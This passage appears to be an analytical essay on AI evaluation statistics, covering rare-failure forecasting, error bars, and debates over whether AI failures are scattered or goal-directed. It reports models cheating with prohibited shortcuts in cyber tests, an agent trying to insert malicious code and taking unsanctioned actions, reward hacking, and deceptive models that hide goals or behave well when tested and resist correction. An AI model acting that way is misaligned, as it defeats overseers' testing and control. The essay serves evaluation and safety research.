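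By the same arithmetic, a system that succeeds in every test run may still fail some of the time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an exercise in which a model has to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 78 per cent. A configuration error had also given the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The error affected every run, so comparing the runs would not have revealed it.

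### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. They measure the probability that a prompt will produce a bad output, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording whether it did. When the bad output is one specific text, a program can calculate this probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token, so it can detect a one-in-a-million chance without generating a million answers.

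The forecast uses the most dangerous queries in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and then apply the formula to larger n.

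Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 6 to 4 as n rises from 100 to 1,000. The formula multiplies −log Q by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in n. The predicted elicitation probability of the worst query is 0.2 per cent among 10,000 queries, 1.7 per cent among 100,000 and 6.5 per cent among a million.

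Failures can become likely even if no query is dangerous by itself. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to p_n and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

With 100,000 queries that each have one chance in 100,000, this is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries about how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predicted elicitation probability of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72 per cent of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent.

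The average error was larger than these figures suggest, at 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. If the 72 per cent refers to the same forecasts, the method is usually close, but the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Its errors lean towards caution, since it underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, underestimated it in 72 per cent.

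In another experiment, a Claude model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. They were most interested in cases where no system prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. In those cases, the forecast of the bad answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage is modest, and a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

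The method assumes that the ten worst queries in the test lie on the same curve as the worst queries in use. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the failure, while all other queries are nearly harmless. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such phrase, in which case the curve through its ten worst queries would not reveal the risk.

Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as queries in the test. Attackers break this assumption when they adjust their prompts based on which ones succeed. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was by a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular model might answer billions of queries. Within these limits, the method lets developers estimate how close a test came to a failure, which they can't learn from a clean pass alone. The 3/n rule gives only an upper limit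 on the failure rate, but it needs no assumption about the shape of the tail.

### When one model seems better than another

Much of the published evidence about language models comes from comparing two rates, both of them uncertain. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five models in a set of cyber tests sometimes cheated, for instance by taking prohibited shortcuts. The Decoder gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview.

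The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically strays from the true rate by chance. For a rate p over n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPT-5.4's is 1.6 points. If the other models had about as many runs, the standard error of the difference between GPT-5.4 and Sol is 2.2 points, so their gap of 1.5 points is too small to show which cheats more. The gap of 6.3 points between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three times its standard error and probably real, even allowing for its being the largest of ten possible comparisons.

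Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers report standard errors with their scores and compare models question by question. Comparing this way can make the estimated difference between models much more precise. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions and score 70 and 73 per cent. If the scores are treated as independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points. But if only one model is right on 45 of the questions, and the better model is right on 30 of those, comparing question by question reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Miller also advises grouping related questions, such as several about one passage, because they aren't independent.

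Sampling several answers to each question removes only part of the uncertainty in a test score. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of success on half the questions in a 30-question test and a 10 per cent chance on the rest. With one answer per question, its score has a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs. With 64 answers per question, that falls to 0.7 points. But if the 30 questions are a sample of a wider subject, the score still has a standard error of about 7 points as a measure of ability in that subject, and only more questions will reduce it.

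On small tests, this noise also means that trying more variants tends to raise the best score, even if none of them is better. If ten equally good models each take that 30-question test once, the best score will average about 8 points above their true level, for the same reason that the maximum of noisy value estimates is too high in Q-learning. A paper that reports only the best model's score would show an improvement that doesn't exist.

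Hochlehnert and colleagues found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) that language models' scores on mathematics tests depended heavily on the seed, the sampling settings, the wording of the prompt and even the hardware. When they retested recent models under common conditions, the gains from reinforcement learning were far smaller than the original papers had claimed. Claims about a training method are more uncertain still, because results also vary between training seeds, and repeated tests of one trained model don't measure that variation.

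Software now exists for much of this work. AISI has released HiBayES, which models the nested structure of an evaluation, such as repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subjects. Another tool, optstop, continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. The stopping rule affects how often a test produces a false positive. A tester who checks for a significant difference ten times during a test, and stops at the first one, will find a difference between two identical models about 19 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5.

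### Whether to trust a system that sometimes fails

An accurate failure rate isn't enough to decide whether to rely on a system. Chien and Danks (2025), in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, define trust as making oneself vulnerable because one justifiably expects the other party to act in support of one's values. They argue that random behaviour can undermine this expectation even when failures are rare. Suppose a medical program occasionally suggests a diagnosis that goes against good practice, and nothing distinguishes these suggestions from the rest. Doctors must then check every suggestion to catch the bad ones, but they may stop checking altogether if they don't know about the problem.

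Personal experience is a weak safeguard. Chien and Danks mention a system that produces something unusual once in 10,000 outputs. Someone who has used it 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of having seen nothing wrong, and would need about 6,900 uses for an even chance of seeing a failure. An auditor can collect that many outputs, but Chien and Danks doubt that good behaviour in one setting is a reliable guide to behaviour in another. Astra's opposite results on coding tasks and in cyber simulations support their doubt.

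However, much of a system's variation is harmless. A user who asks for a picture of a grilled cheese sandwich may not care which bread it shows, and in creative work variety can be an advantage. Chien and Danks reject both making all outputs deterministic and letting users control the amount of randomness, because each treats all variation alike. They propose modelling the values of the user and the system, so that only variation that affects those values counts against the system. This rightly focuses on the variation that matters, but an auditor would still have to infer the system's values from its behaviour, and rare failures would be no easier to find.

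Their definition of a stochastic system is also very broad, covering any system with a random process at any stage, including training. A fixed model that always gives the same answer to the same input would count as stochastic because its starting weights were random.

Randomness at the moment of use even makes it possible to reduce errors by repeating a question and taking the majority answer, whereas a deterministic system gives the same answer every time. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority of three attempts is wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time. The gain disappears if the attempts tend to fail together, and voting does not help once an agent has acted. In those cases, people who rely on the system need protection outside it, such as limited access or a reviewer. In the incident that AISI reported in August,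 a human reviewer rejected malicious code that an agent had tried to add to a public software project.

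## Consistent and scattered failures, and what they imply for AI risk

Two systems can fail equally often, but one may make the same mistake whenever it fails while the other makes a different mistake each time. This difference matters for AI risk because the best-known worry is that a system will persistently pursue a goal its designers did not intend, and the failures of such a system should have something in common.

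Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect advanced systems to fail mostly in scattered ways on hard tasks. Maier and colleagues, who named the objective satisfaction assumption, expect strong optimisation to make systems consistently pursue a wrong goal, and conclude that optimisation needs a limit.

### Measuring how scattered errors are

Hägele and colleagues run a trained model many times on the same task, split its error into bias and variance, and define

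error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The value is 0 if every run gives the same wrong result and 1 if the errors cancel out on average. It is 1/5 for the earlier example of a system that outputs 11 or 13 when the right answer is 10, which has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Because all the runs use the same weights, a fault that differs between training seeds but never between runs of one model counts as bias.

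The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question from frontier reasoning models of summer 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tests were GPQA, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), SWE-bench (repairing faults in real software) and a set of safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt.

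SWE-bench uses small automatic checks called unit tests to determine whether a repair works. If a unit test fails in a share q of runs, its average squared error is q, its squared bias is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is 1 − q. Across several tests, error-incoherence is 1 − Σq²/Σq.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every task and for every model. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at that question's median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered. However, asking for more reasoning through the provider's settings slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

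Averaging several answers also reduces error-incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the predictions from E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If the squared bias were 0.1 and the variance 0.3, averaging ten answers would lower error-incoherence from 75 to 23 per cent.

The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less scattered on the MMLU questions that needed little reasoning, but more scattered on those that needed the most. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell more slowly on the hard ones. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five difficulty groups and rose slightly in the hardest. Meta's Llama 3 family did not show this rise.

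In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They take this to mean that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

That reading is open to doubt, because these networks always output the most probable next token. They made the same moves every time from the same starting point, so the variance must come from the 4,096 different starting points. Suppose a network always stops 0.1 short of the lowest point, which is at 0. It ends at −0.1 when it starts on the left and at +0.1 when it starts on the right. If half the runs start on each side, its bias is 0 and its error-incoherence is 1, even though it makes the same mistake every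 time.

### The inference to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that a system could still consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that its designers did train for. That would make it relatively more important to study reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not want. The tasks in their experiments had clear right answers, so the results provide little evidence about reward hacking.

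They also give a theoretical reason. A language model writing text moves through a huge space of possible states, and almost none of the possible systems that do this would optimise a fixed objective. In an online essay, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM answers that almost none would write grammatical English either, yet training produces systems that do. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that nearly every useful property is rare in this sense, and said the point was that each takes hard work to achieve. But developers are already doing that work, so the rarity of optimisers doesn't help predict what kind of systems they will produce.

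Sohl-Dickstein's better argument is that developers work hard to reduce total error but don't try to change how it divides into bias and variance. If so, researchers have to measure whether the remaining errors are scattered.

### What the fraction leaves out

RobertM objects that a fraction doesn't measure the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely "incoherent" but could still pursue harmful goals, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly "coherent".

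Sohl-Dickstein accepted the description of the broken model but replied that the other model's position is still much better than the reverse, because any goal it pursued against its training would differ between copies and over time. The revised blog post accompanying the paper says explicitly that the measure separates the type of error from its frequency.

The reply has some force against fears of many copies working together for months, but less when one run can do the damage. In AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 29.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 6.3 per cent. If each model's chance was the same in every scenario, the formula 1 − q gives an error-incoherence of 71 per cent for Astra and 94 per cent for Sol. Both would count as mostly incoherent, even though a completed attack takes a series of steps towards one result.

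The value also depends on what the tester scores. If an agent gains access to forbidden files by a different route in each run, its behaviour looks scattered when the tester compares actions but consistent when the tester compares outcomes. Varying one's moves at random is even the best strategy in some games.

RobertM's other complaint about the definition is that readers will take "incoherence" in its everyday sense. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, conceded in a comment that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. The measure doesn't capture how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run fit together. Sohl-Dickstein also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and said the blog post was written more hastily than the paper.

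The authors then revised both texts. These are three of the headings from the part of the blog post about AI safety:

| Original heading | Revised heading |
|---|---|
| Variance dominates on complex tasks | Errors are variance dominated on long tasks |
| Scale doesn't imply supercoherence | Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent |
| This shifts alignment priorities | We should worry relatively more about reward hacking |

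The abstract changed in the same way. The conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* stated that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act, whereas the revised version states that their failures become more incoherent. The revised paper still concludes that advanced systems that fail at complex tasks will probably fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. The measurements can't support this conclusion, because they compare final results between runs and don't show what an agent was working towards within a run.

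### Bias is not the same as a wrong goal

The inference to accidents uses bias as a stand-in for misalignment. But a model may give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time because it lacks the ability to answer correctly. RobertM makes this point about the bias of the small networks in the optimiser experiment. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction between ability and propensity unclear, but it matters because if most bias in these tests comes from a lack of ability, a falling share of bias is weak evidence about how often models pursue wrong goals.

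RobertM also says that the paper assumes away deceptive models, which hide a goal of their own until they can act on it. According to Sohl-Dickstein, such a model fits the framework because it would consistently reach an outcome that nobody wanted, which counts as bias. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, those tests measure only its ordinary mistakes, and the hidden goal adds nothing to the measured bias.

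The dispute about model size is easier to settle. RobertM reads the experiments as showing that coherence mostly stayed the same or increased with size. Sohl-Dickstein counted three settings, two of which showed a clear link between greater intelligence and more scattered errors. Those two were the optimiser experiment and a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, people, institutions and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither tests whether larger language models make more scattered errors, so the relevant evidence is the mixed results from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. These results support the modest claim that size alone doesn't reliably remove scattered errors.

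### Why longer runs scatter

More mistakes do not have to be more scattered, so the experiments on length could have come out either way. One commenter thought the finding was trivial, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are random. Suppose, however, that one unit test fails in every run of an easy task, so error-incoherence is 0. If two tests fail in every run of a harder task, error-incoherence is still 0. If instead four tests each fail in half the runs, the average number of failures per run is still two, but error-incoherence is 0.5.

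A stronger objection is that the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one could justify any of them. Long answers would then scatter more than short ones, whoever wrote them, even when both are equally accurate. Splitting the answers at each question's median length doesn't rule this out, because the effect would occur even among answers to the same question.

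The correlation still holds despite the objection, and it may be enough to predict how today's models will fail on long tasks. But it is weak evidence of how reasoning affects a model. In the experiment with the providers' settings, deliberately asking for more reasoning usually made errors slightly less scattered, which also suggests that the length of the reasoning is more a sign of trouble than its cause.

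Long tasks could also produce errors for several different reasons, which a single number pools together:

- The agent loses track of an instruction or warning that it read thousands of tokens earlier.
- It never looks for a piece of information that it needed, although one question or one command would have been enough.
- It has all the relevant information and still takes the harmful action, because its training gave it the wrong priorities for that situation.

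Only the last of these resembles misalignment in the usual sense. Testers could tell the kinds apart by rerunning failed tasks with the forgotten information repeated just before the decision, or with an easy way for the agent to ask for more information. Failures that persist under both changes probably belong to the last kind. The critic who proposed these tests expects forgotten information to explain most scattered errors on long tasks, but has not run the tests. Hägele and colleagues list complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings as an open problem.

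The models in their experiments are no longer at the frontier. Two studies of more recent agents are relevant, although neither calculates error-incoherence. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses repeated runs from 11 families of frontier models and compares each run with the sequence of tool calls that successful runs usually follow. How closely an agent followed this sequence varied most on tasks where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. On those tasks it drifted from the sequence gradually and cumulatively, which fits the idea that errors build up during a run. But on tasks that an agent always failed, it tended to take the same wrong path each time.

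*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs, including some with Gemini 3 Pro. Agents that followed at most two different sequences of actions on a task were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 41 to 65 per cent for those that followed four or more. The pattern reversed on the hardest questions. Of the 61 combinations of model and question in which the agent behaved consistently, 52 ended in answers scored as wrong. This is partly because "hard" questions were defined as those where fewer than 40 per cent of answers were right on average. Even so, agents often fail consistently on hard questions, which would be unexpected if failures were generally scattered.

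### From an unmet objective to a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues describe the errors that keep a trained model from minimising its objective, and add that the objective is only a stand-in for what the designers want. Human preferences are vague, depend on context and differ between people. Many developers therefore train a second model to predict human ratings and use its output as the reward, but that model also has training errors.

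A model has a value G to its designers and a score M that training raises, and the gap between them is ξ = M − G. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. One way to make this precise is to take all the models that a training setup could produce, keep only those whose scores are in the top share α, and let α shrink towards zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied the correlation between M and G among the models that remain.

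According to Maier and colleagues' account of these results, the outcome depends mainly on how quickly extreme values become rare in the tail of each distribution. If extreme values are more common for G than for the gap, optimisation stays useful. As the gap's tail gets heavier, the correlation falls to zero and then becomes negative, and in the worst case the average of G falls without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions.

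Nobody can write G down as a formula, so nobody knows which case applies. Maier and colleagues regard the harmful case as a plausible default, because the gap can grow in many directions that the score leaves open. Their argument also depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals would all give an agent reasons to keep running, acquire resources and avoid correction, though they cite philosophers who dispute it. If that claim holds, a strongly optimised agent with a wrong goal would resist control, and people might be unable to undo the failure. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent.

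### When a gap does harm

A gap does not have to be small to be harmless. Suppose that G and ξ vary independently between models, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is then half noise, but choosing models by their score still works:

| Models kept | Average of G | Correlation of M and G |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| Top 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.19 |

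In this example, stricter selection keeps finding better models even though the correlation goes to zero as the selected models' scores become nearly equal. Maier and colleagues, by contrast, describe optimisation as useless when the correlation goes to zero.

Rare, large gaps are worse. Let ξ be 0 for 999 models in 1,000 and 10 for the remaining one, which exploits a flaw in the scoring rule. The top 1 per cent of models have an average G of 2.4. Nearly all of the top 0.1 per cent exploit the flaw, and their average G is about 0, so the stricter selection removes the whole benefit.

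Even then, the result is no worse than picking a model at random. If the gap is independent of G, selecting by score can't lower the average G, because a higher G always makes a high score easier to reach. Selection does active harm only if whatever raises the score also lowers G. If exploiting the flaw raised a model's score by 10 but lowered its G by 5, the top 0.1 per cent would have an average G of about −5. A real example is the boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race.

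A nonzero gap therefore leads to disaster only if its distribution has a heavy tail and large gaps coincide with real damage. The gap can grow in many directions, but this is only weak evidence for a heavy tail, because the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a bell curve. However, rare, huge errors in a single direction would be enough to produce a heavy tail, and an agent that finds a serious loophole might be such a case. Uncertainty about the tail is a good reason for caution, but it does not make the harmful case likely.

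The theorems also describe a different process from ordinary training. Shrinking α amounts to producing more candidates and keeping the best, whereas longer training changes which models the setup produces. And because the theorems describe a limit, a developer can't use them to determine whether problems begin after a thousand candidates or a trillion.

The gap between a model and its written objective should be considered separately from the gap between that objective and what the designers want. Several departures from the written objective helped in the experiments on gradient noise, where training with small batches gave better results on new pictures. Maier and colleagues are right that trained models almost never satisfy their objectives exactly, but this adds little to their case for a limit. A badly chosen objective would still be a problem, and probably a bigger one, if training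 worked perfectly.

### Whether weaker optimisation is safer

Early stopping appears in the argument both as a reason why models miss their objectives and as a remedy. It gives up some of the value of a correct objective, but it can also keep a model from exploiting a loophole that only strong optimisation would find.

However, imperfect optimisation can still push hard towards something other than the objective, so it is not always weaker. Q-learning with noisy estimates favours actions whose value it has overestimated. When rewards were random, clipped updates steadily pushed a model towards what it already tended to write. Making such procedures less exact would not reduce the pressure that Maier and colleagues fear, and might add a new gap for it to act on.

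Developers already use the KL penalty in reinforcement learning to limit optimisation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength β, the exact optimum can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This maximum is about 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. For β = 0.001 it is about 10⁴³⁴, which is too large to limit optimisation in practice.

If nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, nobody can know how much safety margin a given limit leaves, which makes it hard to decide where to set one. Developers could look for the breaking point as they go, by regularly comparing the score with careful human judgement and stopping when the two diverge. Maier and colleagues would presumably answer that this comes too late for an agent that can resist correction or hide its behaviour. The strength of that answer depends on the strength of the claim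 about instrumental convergence.

### Where the arguments conflict

Both papers treat badly chosen objectives as a serious danger. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from the training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers intended. As models become more capable, they expect the first part and the variance to shrink, leaving the second part to dominate if the objective is poor. They agree with Maier and colleagues that failures in such cases will be consistent.

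For capable agents on long tasks with an imperfect but reasonable objective, Maier and colleagues expect more optimisation to make failures more purposeful, while Hägele and colleagues expect many of the remaining failures to be accidents. The practical advice also conflicts. Stopping training early would leave scattered errors that more training could reduce, but Maier and colleagues' view implies that longer training would bring the system closer to the breaking point.

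Researchers could test these predictions by training agents for different lengths of time on a reward with a known flaw, and scoring them both on that reward and on a slower, more careful measure of what the designers want. At each stage, they would run every agent many times on short and long tasks. If Goodhart's law takes hold as Maier and colleagues expect, the squared bias on the careful measure should start to rise while the reward is still improving. If accidents dominate, that bias should keep falling, and variance should make up a growing share of the error as tasks get longer. The researchers would have to report the size of both the squared bias and the variance, because variance's share of the error can rise even while both are shrinking.

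Testers would also need to examine the failed runs themselves. In the incident that AISI reported in August, Mythos 5 failed in 9 of 43 runs, which gives an error-incoherence of 79 per cent, although most of the unsanctioned actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. Testers could copy such a run shortly after it goes wrong, continue it many times in a simulation, and block the agent's original route. If most copies find another way to the same unwanted result, the agent is pursuing a goal, even if few runs ever begin to do so. If the copies reach unrelated results, the failure is closer to an accident.
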